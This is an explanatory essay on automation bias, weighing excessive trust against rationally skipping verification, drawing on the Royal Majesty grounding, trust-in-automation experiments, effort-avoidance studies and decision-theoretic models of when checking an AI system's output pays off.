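# Causes of automation bias: excessive trust or rational skipping of verification

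## What automation bias is and how it is measured

Automation bias occurs when people make errors because they rely on an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. Psychologists began studying it in the 1990s, mainly in aircraft cockpits, and later researchers found it in medical diagnosis and in work with AI systems. In each setting, people accept wrong outputs that a check would have caught. One explanation is that they trust the system more than its reliability warrants. Another is that checking takes more effort than its expected benefit justifies, so skipping it is rational even for people who judge the system's reliability correctly.

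### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On the evening of 10 June 1995, the cruise ship Royal Majesty, with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island, Massachusetts. Its officers believed they were about 17 miles away, in the shipping lanes to Boston. Nobody was hurt, and the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the error to a loose antenna cable (*Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty*, 1997).

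The cable came away from the ship's GPS antenna about 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. Without satellite signals, the GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. This estimate didn't account for wind or current. The autopilot steered by it as if it were a satellite fix, and by the following evening wind and sea had pushed the ship far west of its track.

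The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which calculates position using radio stations on land, and it showed the correct position at the site of the grounding. The second officer, who had the last watch, testified that he did not compare the Loran-C and GPS positions because he regarded Loran-C as a backup in case the GPS failed. The chief officer, who had the watch before him, testified that he compared them at five and six o'clock and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the other evidence, because about an hour later he identified a radar target as the buoy at the entrance to the shipping lanes, when it was probably a different buoy some 17 miles to the west. The NTSB concluded that nobody was deliberately cross-checking.

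Every hour the officers copied the GPS coordinates onto a paper chart, but this could not independently check the autopilot's map, because both used the same receiver. The alarm they relied on had the same flaw. It was set to sound when the GPS position and the autopilot's estimate differed by more than 200 metres, but once the cable was loose, both came from the same compass and speed readings. Then the lookouts reported red lights where there should have been none, and later blue and white water ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports but took no action.

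The NTSB's statement of probable cause listed the officers' "overreliance" on the automated bridge system first, followed by poor training, poor equipment design and the second officer's failure to act on the warnings. Lützhöft and Dekker (2002), in *On Your Watch*, object that saying what the officers should have done does not explain why they acted as they did. They assume that people act reasonably given their knowledge, goals and limited resources. The NTSB found that the crew lacked knowledge of the receiver's dead-reckoning mode, but Lützhöft and Dekker hold that the whole bridge crew knew of the mode and never imagined that the signal could be lost so suddenly and completely. This disagreement matters because an officer who has never heard of a type of failure cannot weigh its probability.

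### Automation bias, complacency and two kinds of error

The usual definition of automation bias comes from the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who in 1996 described it as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a rule of thumb that saves effort. Their wording leaves open whether using the rule is a mistake. Some newer definitions imply that it is. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define the term as a tendency to "over-rely" on an automated system, which makes excess part of the meaning.

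Overreliance means accepting a system's output when it is wrong or when one's own judgement would have done better. The word is easy to apply in hindsight. A clerk who accepts a thousand outputs, three of them wrong, has overrelied three times. It is a separate question whether she should have verified all thousand, meaning compared each one with independent evidence before acting on it.

An omission error is a failure to act on a problem because the system did not flag it. The Royal Majesty's officers made one when they assumed the GPS was working properly because the position alarm had not gone off. A commission error is following the system's wrong advice despite available evidence against it. A pilot makes one by shutting down an engine because a warning light indicates a fire, although every engine gauge reads normal. Some real cases are hard to classify. The second officer's last half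 hour began as an omission error but came to look more like a commission error, since by then he was keeping to a displayed track that the lookouts' reports contradicted.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, and so missing its failures or noticing them late. Researchers often leave this standard unstated, although the definition depends on it. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for their attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice does not remove it. The review treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping phenomena in which attention is central, which is one reason to doubt that a person's opinion of the system fully explains them.

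### Why reliance is not evidence of trust

Trust is an attitude, the belief that a system will perform well, while reliance is the behaviour of acting on its output. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, adopt a definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. They describe trust as a latent variable, which researchers have to infer because they cannot observe it directly. Reliance can be observed directly, for example by checking whether a ship's officer steers by the displayed position.

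Trusting a system and skipping verification often occur together, but either can occur without the other. A nurse on a crowded ward may act on a monitor reading she half doubts because she has no time to take the measurement by hand. An accountant may trust a spreadsheet completely and still add up the columns because audit rules require it.

Anyone who infers trust from reliance misclassifies both of these people and also assumes the cause without testing it. Suppose a researcher watches people accept outputs without checking, scores this as high trust, and then explains the acceptance by the trust. The explanation only restates the observation, and it rules out, without a test, the possibility that these people skipped the check because it was not worth their time. The word "overreliance" in an accident report can lead readers to the same mistake, because it describes what the officers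 did but sounds like the reason they did it.

### How researchers measure checking and trust

The simplest measure is a count of errors. The experimenter plants failures that the aid does not report, or has the aid give wrong advice, then counts how many failures people miss and how often they follow the advice. The count needs a comparison group without the aid, because people also miss things without automation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared error rates in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. The participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom flew with the aid, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). Those without an aid outperformed those whose aid was very reliable but not perfect.

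So the aid changed what people did, but we can't tell how from the error count alone. A participant who missed a failure may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked without taking it in. One who followed wrong advice may have read the gauge that contradicted it and believed the computer instead. A missed failure also doesn't prove that someone monitored too little. A person with good reason to inspect only one output in ten will miss about nine in ten failures if the failures occur at random.

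Experimenters can observe checking directly by hiding the raw data behind buttons and logging what participants open before they decide. This gives them data on every decision, including the many on which the aid was right and no error was possible. But participants can open a window without understanding its contents, and they may check less than they would at work because clicking takes slightly more effort than glancing at a neighbouring gauge. The researcher must also decide which information counts as independent. A log from the Royal Majesty's bridge would have shown officers consulting the GPS every hour, but those checks would not have counted as verification.

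An eye tracker doesn't require a click. It records where a person looks and for how long, so it can show that someone never looked at a gauge. It provides weaker evidence that someone who did look took anything in. The Royal Majesty's GPS receiver displayed the letters "DR", for dead reckoning, between the two rows of digits that gave the position. Lützhöft and Dekker say the letters were about one-sixth the size of the digits, and argue that the officers saw only a position because that was what they expected to see. An eye tracker would probably have recorded them looking within about a centimetre of the warning.

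Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires, typically by having people rate how much they agree with a set of statements. This way, they ask about the attitude instead of inferring it from behaviour. Kohn and colleagues find several faults in how the field uses questionnaires. Inexperienced researchers tend to write their own questions without validating them. One or two ratings per session can miss changes in trust as the system succeeds and fails. Researchers also use "trust" to mean different things in different questionnaires: a general disposition to trust, a judgement of how able the system is, or the willingness to depend on it now.

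Determining whether trust is excessive requires knowing the person's calibration, meaning how closely their estimate of the system's reliability matches its actual reliability. A rating of six out of seven for "I trust this system" can't be converted into an error rate. Asking people how many outputs in a hundred they expect to be wrong gives a number that can be compared with the actual error rate. Even then, people who answer after the task may infer that they trusted the system from the fact that they did not check it.

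### Two explanations for a skipped check

If trust is the cause, the person's estimate of the system's reliability is too high. The estimate may come from a long run of good results or from the system's reputation, and the person stops checking because nothing seems to need a check. With a correct estimate, the same person would check more. Parts of the NTSB's analysis fit this explanation. The GPS had been reliable for three and a half years, the officers' testimony suggested that they thought it superior to the other instruments, and the NTSB concluded that they may have thought a second source of position was unnecessary.

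Rational skipping does not require such a misjudgement. A check takes time and effort away from other work, and a person skips it when the benefit they expect is too small to justify that burden on them. They may know exactly how often the system fails. On the Royal Majesty, the GPS and Loran-C receivers stood in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch spent most of his time, so a check usually meant leaving his seat. The officers did go to the chart every hour anyway, and looking at the Loran-C then would have taken very little extra effort. But after three and a half good years, the benefit of looking probably seemed very small too.

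Years of good performance by a system can support either explanation, excessive trust or rational skipping of verification, because both depend on how reliable the user thinks the system is. A user who overestimates its reliability also underestimates the benefit of checking it.

### Automation bias in work with AI

The same question now applies to many more people than pilots and ships' officers. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. They find that evidence of automation bias in work with generative AI has accumulated since January 2025, and that the bias's size and persistence appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The causes they name include overlooking signs of error, believing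 that the system's judgement is better than one's own, and preferring mental shortcuts, which they call a strong predictor of the bias.

Their main example is a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed labels that they were told came from an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and also when they had more favourable attitudes toward AI. The experiment appears to be the one in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), where about half of the annotators had answered a survey about their attitudes to automation and AI one week before the task, so doing the task could not have influenced their answers. The effect of effort does not establish rational skipping, because the extra effort was in making the correction, and an annotator could have checked a label, noticed the error and left it. Nor does the effect of attitudes establish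 excessive trust, since someone can view AI favourably and still know accurately how often the system errs.

The choice of remedy depends on whether people trust the system too much or skip verification for rational reasons. One measure Bengio and colleagues list is helping users form accurate expectations of a system's performance. That should work on people who overrate the system, but it would do little for someone who already knows the error rate and has decided that checking is not worth the time. Greater accountability, which researchers have proposed for older kinds of automation, would give such a person more to lose from a missed error. Bengio and colleagues also point out that people may hand work to AI systems because it is convenient, so any rule that forces them to do the work without the system goes against their incentives.

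## How excessive trust leads people to stop checking

The trust explanation holds only if people overestimate the system's reliability and that overestimate causes them to check less.

### From a good record to a missed error

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) sorts the information behind trust into three kinds: what the system has done so far, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. New users have no record to judge by, so the designers' stated purpose can strongly influence their trust. In a 1996 experiment by Muir and Moray, operators who had read a description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust based on that purpose, which the researchers called faith. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust, so its importance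 is uncertain.

Reputation and appearance also affect trust. People usually respond more slowly to a warning system after it has given false alarms, but Lee and See describe an experiment in which gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect. In studies of target detection, more realistic images increased people's trust and made them rely more on the computer's cues. Pilots were also more inclined to follow an aid's advice blindly when it came with detailed pictures, which can accompany bad advice as easily as good.

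Experience can correct these first impressions only if people notice the errors. Suppose a clerk receives 1,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, and checks 100 of them at random. She will find about ten errors and correctly estimate an error rate of 10% if she considers only the outputs she checked. But if she also counts every unchecked output that caused no visible trouble as a success, she will estimate 1% and may check even less. Lee and See describe this loop, in which people may monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing even though faults occasionally occur.

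Lee and See distinguish two failures of calibration: overtrust, where trust exceeds what the automation can do, and distrust, where trust falls short of what it can do. They also describe trust in terms of resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust differs between better and worse systems. Someone who trusts a system that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 90% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust follows the state of a particular function at a particular moment.

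The Royal Majesty case illustrates how trust can be accurate in general but excessive in a specific situation. A very high estimate of the GPS receiver's reliability was correct over three and a half years, but badly wrong once the antenna cable came loose. An officer who knew the receiver's long-run failure rate exactly could still have overtrusted it that evening, and a questionnaire asking how often the GPS failed would not have detected the overtrust.

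Lee and See therefore advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, for example by showing users how a system's past performance depended on the situation. But appropriate trust doesn't guarantee appropriate reliance. In their model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to action. Workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of engaging the automation also affect the intention, and a lack of time can prevent a person from acting on it. Lee and See also mention Moray's rival explanation for reduced monitoring, in which operators weigh the burden of looking against the probability of a failure and may be monitoring about as much as they should.

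### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated juice plant

John Lee and Neville Moray (1992, 1994) studied how trust changes as people work with a system. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes the procedure. Participants ran a simulated orange juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. They could run each of the plant's three subsystems by hand or leave it to an automatic controller, and could switch whenever they liked. One subsystem failed periodically under both manual and automatic control. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in their own manual control.

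Trust fell after a fault and recovered gradually. The fault had its largest effect immediately and a smaller one over later trials. A fault in one controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Whether participants used the automation depended on their confidence in their own ability as well as their trust in the controllers. Those with high self-confidence and low trust leaned towards manual control, and those with low self-confidence leaned towards the automatic controllers.

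Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. A statistical model based on trust, self-confidence and individual biases explained 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much participants used the plant's automatic controllers. The fit is strong, but it doesn't isolate the effect of trust. Dzindolet and colleagues note that Lee and Moray's participants rarely switched between manual and automatic control within a session, even after a failure. Some of the fit may therefore reflect stable preferences largely unrelated to the plant's performance. *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) later modelled the choice as a preference that develops over a series of decisions.

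Choosing automatic control also doesn't mean failing to check it, since an operator can leave a pump on automatic and still watch it closely. Lee's fourth experiment is more relevant because it examined what information operators looked at. He found that they monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. This supports the link between trust and checking, but it doesn't show that anyone's trust was excessive, since it is sensible to watch a faulty controller more closely than a sound one.

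### Authority and the expectation of a near-perfect machine

According to Dzindolet and colleagues, Mosier and Skitka proposed three reasons why people use automation inappropriately: it saves them mental effort, they treat the computer as an authority, and they feel less responsible for a result when they share the work with a machine. Under the authority hypothesis, people follow the computer's decision because they believe it is more reliable and so trust it more.

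Lee and See observe that we trust engineers we have never met because their profession requires an education and is regulated. Similarly, someone might trust a new diagnostic program because computers are generally good at calculation. This is a reasonable first guess, but it becomes a mistake if the program performs worse than the user expects and the user never revises the guess.

Dzindolet and her colleagues measured how accurate people expected an aid to be before they had any experience with it. They told students that they would see 200 slides of terrain and decide whether each one contained a camouflaged soldier. Half the students expected to see the decisions of a computer program called a contrast detector before making their own, and the other half expected to see those of a previous participant. The researchers told both groups that their aid was not perfect. On average, students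 predicted that the computer would make 14.19 errors and the person 46.17, which means they expected the computer to be right about 93% of the time and the person about 77%.

This is good evidence that people expect fewer errors from a machine than from a person doing the same job. It is weaker evidence of excessive trust, because a prediction of 14 errors is too optimistic only if the machine makes more than 14. In a related experiment with the same kind of slides, the researchers used aids that were right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. The students' average prediction would have been too optimistic for all three, but only slightly so for the most accurate one.

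*The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) describes three further studies of trust in which students at Cameron University looked for camouflaged soldiers in slides of Fort Sill with the help of an automated aid. Tasks like this are limited evidence about checking. In the experiments that Dzindolet and colleagues described in 2001, each slide appeared for about three-quarters of a second, so participants could compare the aid's answer with their memory of the slide but couldn't look again. High expectations of the aid may explain why they accepted its answer, but not why someone would stop making a check that was available.

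### Belief, feeling and habit

"People trust the system too much" can mean that they underestimate its error rate, that they feel confident without any estimate in mind, or that they defer to it out of habit. These can occur together, but they have different causes and call for different remedies.

A mistaken belief is the easiest of these to test. If someone expects one output in a hundred to be wrong but ten are, a researcher can measure the gap. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a model by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman that defines trust purely as a belief, the probability a person assigns to the system working correctly in a given situation. This version of the trust explanation is also the closest to rational skipping. A person may sensibly weigh the benefit of a check against the time and effort it takes, and go wrong only because she underestimates the error rate. If so, she should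 check more once she learns the true rate.

A feeling of confidence would explain why someone who knows the correct figure still feels no need to check. Lee and See argue that people feel trust as well as reason about it, and that feeling influences reasoning more than the reverse. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling experiment in which researchers measured skin conductance, a physical sign of emotion. Healthy participants reacted to risky choices, and began to avoid them, before they could consciously recognise the risk.

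This shows that a feeling can guide a choice before a person has a clear belief about it. But the participants' feelings steered them away from losses, so the experiment is not evidence that feelings make people too confident. A feeling can do that only if it responds to something other than performance, such as the realism of a display. Even the effect of realistic images may come from a mistaken belief instead of a feeling, because viewers may have reasoned that a system with detailed pictures has good data.

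People can defer to a machine out of habit, without rating its reliability highly or feeling confident in it. Dzindolet and colleagues describe the crash of an American Airlines Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, in December 1995. The crew typed part of the code for a navigation beacon near Cali, and the flight computer listed the matching beacons, with one at Bogotá first. The crew picked the first item, which Dzindolet and colleagues call an "overlearned behavior". The aircraft began turning towards Bogotá and soon hit a mountain. The crew may have thought highly of the computer, but they could have picked the top item just because they had presumably done so many times before.

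Experiments also provide some evidence that people defer to automated aids. Lee and See cite research suggesting that people may comply with a message worded as a command but not with one that only gives information. In the experiment with aids of 60%, 75% and 90% accuracy, students saw the aid's answer before giving their own. Their estimated probability of error was 0.27 when the aid was wrong and 0.13 when it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues interpret this as a tendency to overrely on the aid, but the comparison doesn't prove overreliance. Anyone who gives an aid's answer any weight, even the correct weight, will tend to make more errors when the aid is wrong.

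More tellingly, the pattern was the same whatever the aid's accuracy. Someone calculating how far to follow an aid should have followed the 90% accurate aid much more than the 60% accurate one. The students may have forgotten the figure, since the researchers gave it to them only near the beginning. But if they were deferring out of habit, calling the cause trust is misleading, because trust is an attitude, and correcting it may not change a routine that people follow without thinking.

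### Where the explanation is most convincing

Excessive trust seems most plausible as an explanation when people have a lot to lose and a check would have taken little effort. The Royal Majesty's officers were on board the ship they were steering, and they were already going to the chart every hour. Someone who risks his life to save a few seconds has probably misjudged the risk, unless the chance of failure is so small that the check isn't worth even that much time.

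The explanation also accounts for how capable people can keep misjudging a system for years. They start out expecting machines to perform well, the system usually does, and because they rarely check it, they miss many of its errors. Experience then makes them more confident in the system without making their judgement of it more accurate. Research supports parts of this account. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people start with this favourable expectation, and Lee found that operators look less at automation they trust. Neither study measured how much people overestimated a system and then followed the same people as they checked it less and missed an error as a result.

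### Underuse after visible errors

People also reject reliable systems, which they would not do if they simply expected too much of machines. Dzindolet and colleagues describe another set of experiments in which students judged each slide on their own and saw the contrast detector's answer only afterwards. After 200 slides, the students chose whether their own answers or the detector's would determine their reward, $0.50 in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer on ten randomly chosen slides. Even among students who had learned that the detector performed far better than they did, 81% chose their own answers. In a similar experiment by Moes and colleagues, 67% of students ignored an aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

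High expectations may be part of the reason. Lee and See report that people who expect a system to be perfect may stop using it when it isn't, and that the worst behaviour people see from a system tends to determine how much they trust it. Trust also depends on how well people understand a fault. In some experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large but constant one. People will also rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance.

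Lee and Moray found that operators who had lost trust in automation did not fully regain it when the automation became more reliable. Lee and See suggest that this may be because operators who had switched to manual control could no longer see the automatic controller working. People who trust a system may similarly fail to see its errors.

Dzindolet and colleagues explain both overuse and underuse through relative trust, in which people compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are. They may overestimate both. Lee and See describe a study in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well as they did. People also refuse aids for reasons other than distrust. In one of the coupon experiments, 23% of the students said they trusted the aid less than themselves, while others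 gave moral reasons, such as that it was fairer for their reward to depend on their own work.

Relative trust is a plausible idea, but after the fact it can account for almost any result. Researchers can explain overuse of an aid by saying that people overrated it, and underuse by saying that they overrated themselves. To test the idea, researchers need to measure how people rate both the aid and themselves before seeing what they do.

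If visible errors can destroy trust, as the evidence on underuse suggests, then excessive trust should last mainly where errors are rare or hard to notice. The error in the Royal Majesty's GPS was hard to notice because the device kept displaying a plausible position after it lost the satellite signal. If people don't check the output of a program that makes an obvious mistake every day, they probably have a reason other than excessive trust.

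*From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a review by Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), also found that levels of trust do not correspond neatly to how people use automation. Some people reported high trust but then chose manual control, while others reported low trust but still overused automation that performed poorly, particularly when their workload was high. People who follow a system they distrust are not doing so because they overestimate it.

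## When skipping a check is the rational choice

Checking a system's output takes time and effort every time, but it benefits the person only if the output is wrong, the check reveals the error, and the error would have hurt them. When errors are rare, the total time and effort spent checking can outweigh the harm it prevents.

### The expected gain from a check

Suppose a clerk is deciding whether to check an output from an automated system. Let *e* be the system's error rate, *d* the chance that a check finds an error if there is one, *L* the clerk's loss from an undetected error, and *c* the cost of the check to her. If she skips the check, her expected loss is *e* × *L*. If she checks, she pays *c* for certain and still misses some errors, so her expected loss is *c* + *e* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. Comparing the two shows that she should check only if

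*e* × *d* × *L* > *c*

The left side is the expected gain from the check. If 2% of outputs contain an error, the check finds 80% of errors, and each missed error costs $50, the expected gain is 0.02 × 0.8 × $50 = $0.80. The check costs $1, so she should skip it. Over 1,000 outputs, checking everything would cost her $1,000 and save $800 by catching 16 of the 20 errors, leaving her $200 worse off than if she had checked nothing.

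Dividing *c* by *d* × *L* gives the threshold error rate, which here is 2.5%. Someone who follows the rule skips a check by mistake only when their estimate of the error rate is below the threshold and the true rate is above it. If the true rate is 2% and the clerk believes it is 1%, she trusts the system too much, but skipping the check is still the right choice. If the true rate is 4% and she believes it is 1%, she skips checks that cost $1 each and would save her $1.60 on average.

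Error rates usually vary from one output to the next. If one in ten of the odd-looking outputs is wrong, checking each of them gains $4, so the clerk should check those and pass the rest. She can also choose among kinds of check. A glance that costs $0.05 and finds a fifth of the errors gains $0.20 on an ordinary output, so it is worth making even though the full check is not. If people skip checks rationally, then, they should more often check selectively or partially than not at all. It is hard to explain as rational skipping when someone ignores an obvious sign of error, unless noticing the sign would itself have taken effort.

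The rule assumes that an error is free to correct once the clerk finds it, and it ignores checks that wrongly flag a correct output. It also treats a 1% chance of losing $5,000 as equal to a certain loss of $50, although many people would pay extra to avoid the large loss. Finally, *L* includes only the clerk's own loss, which can be much smaller than the harm the error does to others.

Even if the officers of the Royal Majesty had only a modest amount to lose personally, their failure to check the Loran-C receiver is hard to call rational. Suppose a grounding would have cost an officer $50,000 in future pay, and a look at the receiver cost him $0.10 of effort and had a 0.8 chance of revealing a wrong position. He should look unless the chance of an error is below one in 400,000. The GPS had worked for three and a half years, or about 30,000 hours at most, which is too short a record to establish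 that failures are so rare. The dollar figures are invented, but the loss would have to be many times smaller to change the result.

### Deferring to a less accurate system

*When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to a person who must either accept an AI system's advice or solve the task alone. The person earns a reward γ for a right final answer and incurs a penalty β for a wrong one. Solving the task alone takes effort worth λ, whether or not the answer is right.

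| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the advice | γ | −β |
| Solve the task alone | γ − λ | −β − λ |

P_AI is the probability that the advice is right, and P_H is the probability that the person would be right working alone. On average, accepting is worth P_AI × γ − (1 − P_AI) × β, which equals P_AI × (γ + β) − β. Solving alone is worth P_H × (γ + β) − β − λ. The −β appears on both sides and cancels, and dividing the rest by γ + β gives the condition under which a rational person accepts the advice:

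P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β)

The sum γ + β is the difference in value between being right and being wrong. The last term is therefore the effort as a fraction of that difference, and it equals how much accuracy a rational person will give up to avoid the effort.

Suppose the person would be right 80% of the time and the system is right 75% of the time, with λ = 1 and γ + β = 10. The threshold is 0.80 − 0.10 = 0.70, so she should accept advice from a system she knows is less accurate than she is. If γ and β are both 5, accepting earns her 2.5 on average and solving alone earns her 2. She would be right five more times in a hundred working alone, which adds 0.5 per task, but the effort subtracts 1. She is overrelying on the system, since her own judgement would be more accurate, even though she has not misjudged its reliability.

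Raising the stakes reduces the problem. If γ + β were 100 and the effort still 1, the threshold would be 0.79, and she should solve the task herself. Holstein and colleagues propose another remedy, a bonus θ for each task that a person solves correctly alone. A bonus of λ/P_H, which is 1.25 in this example, exactly offsets the effort, so she should then accept advice only from a system that is right at least 80% of the time. They tested bonuses in an experiment with 180 participants.

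The model assumes that the person knows how likely the advice is to be right, which rules out excessive trust. It therefore proves that overreliance can occur without excessive trust, but provides no evidence of how often this happens. Holstein and colleagues acknowledge that λ and P_H are hard to observe and vary across people and tasks. They expect overreliance to be especially serious in medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation, where large caseloads keep effort burdensome and pay may not reflect the value of independent judgement.

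Checking an answer is also different from solving the task alone. If the person can check only by redoing the task, and she prefers her own answer whenever the two differ, she will be right 80% of the time, the same as without the advice. But confirming an answer is often easier than finding one. If the same effort of 1 let her find and correct 80% of the system's errors, the check would gain 0.25 × 0.8 × 10 = 2, which is more than the effort, so she should make it. So even when accepting advice is better than working alone, checking it first may be better still.

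### What a check costs

Of everything a check requires, time is the easiest to measure. A worker who is paid per item and earns $30 an hour loses $1 by spending two minutes on a check, if she could otherwise have spent those minutes earning. A worker on an hourly wage with nothing else to do loses almost nothing by checking.

Checking also takes time from other tasks, and how much that matters depends on what is waiting. If verifying a monitor reading takes two minutes, a nurse with six patients gives up more by doing it than a nurse with one. This could explain why complacency appears mainly when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as the 2010 review of complacency and bias found. But limited attention alone would produce the same pattern, without anyone weighing whether a check was worth the time.

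Checking can also take mental effort, such as holding figures in memory or working out what the answer should have been. *The economics of cognitive effort* (2013) discusses a proposal by Kurzban and colleagues that links the effort people feel to opportunity costs, meaning the value of whatever else they could be doing. If that is right, anyone who counts both effort and neglected tasks as downsides of checking may be counting the same loss twice.

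Finally, overriding a system can be socially awkward. The clerk may have to explain to a supervisor why she rejected an output that everyone else accepts, and she will look foolish if she is wrong. This awkwardness arises only when she acts on an error she has found, so it reduces the benefit of the check instead of adding to *c*. With an error rate of 3%, the check in the earlier example gains $1.20 and is worth making. If the awkwardness of each override is as bad for her as losing $10, the gain drops to 0.03 × 0.8 × $40 = $0.96, and she should skip the check. *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand* (Kool, McGuire and colleagues, 2010) lists social exclusion among the costs of acting, alongside pain and lost money, but its experiments test only mental effort.

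### Evidence that people treat mental effort as a cost

Psychologists and economists had long assumed that people avoid mental work as they avoid physical work. To test this, Kool and colleagues had 43 people each choose between two decks of cards 500 times. Each card showed a coloured number. If it was blue, participants said whether it was less than five, and if it was purple, whether it was even. The colour changed from the previous trial 10% of the time in one deck and 90% of the time in the other, which was harder because people had to keep switching questions. The researchers didn't tell participants about this difference. On average, people chose the easier deck on 68% of trials, and 36 of the 43 chose it more than half the time.

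The researchers designed the experiment to exclude other reasons for this preference. They told participants that the session would last an hour whatever their pace, so nobody had reason to expect the easier deck to let them leave sooner. Fourteen participants made proportionally more errors with the easier deck and still chose it on 80% of trials, so avoiding errors can't be the whole reason. Twelve said they hadn't noticed this difference between the decks, and they chose the easier one on 71% of trials. People can apparently avoid effort without realising it, so asking workers why they skipped a check may not reveal that effort was the cause.

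In another of their experiments, participants played a game in which they could win by either filling or clearing a grid. When a sudden change in the grid made the other strategy faster, they kept to their old, slower one in 43% of cases. In similar positions at the start of a game, they chose the slower strategy 34% of the time. When a new group received 1 or 10 cents for each completed game, they chose the slower strategy in 32% of cases after a change and 30% at the start, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. If people keep to a strategy to avoid effort, payment should reduce this bias, and it did. Ten cents had no more effect than one, perhaps because one cent had already removed the bias.

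Later experiments have repeated the main result. In *The transdiagnostic structure of mental effort avoidance*, about 800 people chose the easier of two similar options 65% of the time. In *Investigating an effort avoidance account of attentional strategy choice*, the figure was 87%, and 92% of participants favoured the easier task. *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* (Westbrook, Kester and Braver, 2013) measured how far effort reduced the value people placed on a monetary reward. The reduction varied with task difficulty, reward size, age and how much mental work people generally do. Some people will even accept pain to avoid thinking. In *Forced choices reveal a trade-off between cognitive effort and physical pain*, participants chose between the two, and *Bumpy ride ahead* summarises the result as a willingness to trade one for the other.

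It is less certain that thinking is unpleasant in itself. A meta-analysis by David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), covering 358 tasks and 4,670 people, found that tasks rated as more mentally effortful were also rated as more frustrating (standardised association 0.85). Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the effort ratings measure how difficult a task is rather than how hard people think. They add that the tasks may not have included thinking that people choose to do. This second objection is weaker for checks that an employer requires, but it would apply to someone who enjoys catching errors.

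People also differ considerably in how much they avoid effort. In *The roles of intrinsic motivation and capability-related factors in cognitive effort-based decision-making*, participants were on the whole fairly indifferent between two similar levels of difficulty, and some preferred the harder one. Ability alone doesn't explain avoidance. Kool and colleagues found, in a sample of 19, that people who were slower at switching between tasks avoided it more, but in the sample of about 800, people with higher IQs avoided effort slightly more than others.

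None of these participants were checking a system's output, so we can't infer from the experiments how strongly people doing so would avoid effort. The experiments do show that effort influences choices when little else is at stake, as is the case for someone who works with a very reliable system. If only one output in 10,000 is wrong, and a check is otherwise like the clerk's, its expected gain is 0.4 cents. Even a slight reluctance to think could outweigh that. According to Kool and Botvinick (2014), the research indicates that people reliably exert mental control only when they have a relevant incentive.

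### Full optimisation, rational inattention and rules of thumb

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses an ideal decision-maker as a benchmark. She perceives all the available information perfectly, so she never has to ask whether looking is worth the effort, and she chooses between a human's recommendation and an AI system's in whatever way earns the best expected score. An employer who cares only about the quality of decisions has good reason to compare workers with her, but a worker can fall short of this benchmark without being irrational.

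The economic standard of rational inattention does count the effort of checking. Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, define it as choosing what information to gather to maximise the expected payoff from later decisions minus the cost of the information. This extends the simple rule for checking, because a person can choose how closely to look and what to look for, as well as whether to look. Many economists assume that the cost is proportional to the expected fall in uncertainty, as measured by Shannon entropy. Under that assumption, a quick look that leaves a person unsure has a lower cost than a thorough one that settles the matter.

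Even with this flexibility, the best choice can be to skip the check entirely. The threshold for doing so follows from a formula in *Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2023). If correctly accepting or rejecting an output is worth 1, and processing a unit of information takes effort worth κ, the person should accept every output unchecked when the system's error rate is at or below 1/(1 + exp(1/κ)). This threshold is 1.8% for κ = 0.25 and 11.9% for κ = 0.5, so doubling the effort in this case makes more than six times as many errors acceptable without a check.

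In a model by Boyacı and colleagues, accurate input from a machine always improves a rational person's overall accuracy, but it can make some errors, such as false positives, more frequent. It can also lead the person to exert more effort when they are most constrained, for example by time pressure or multitasking.

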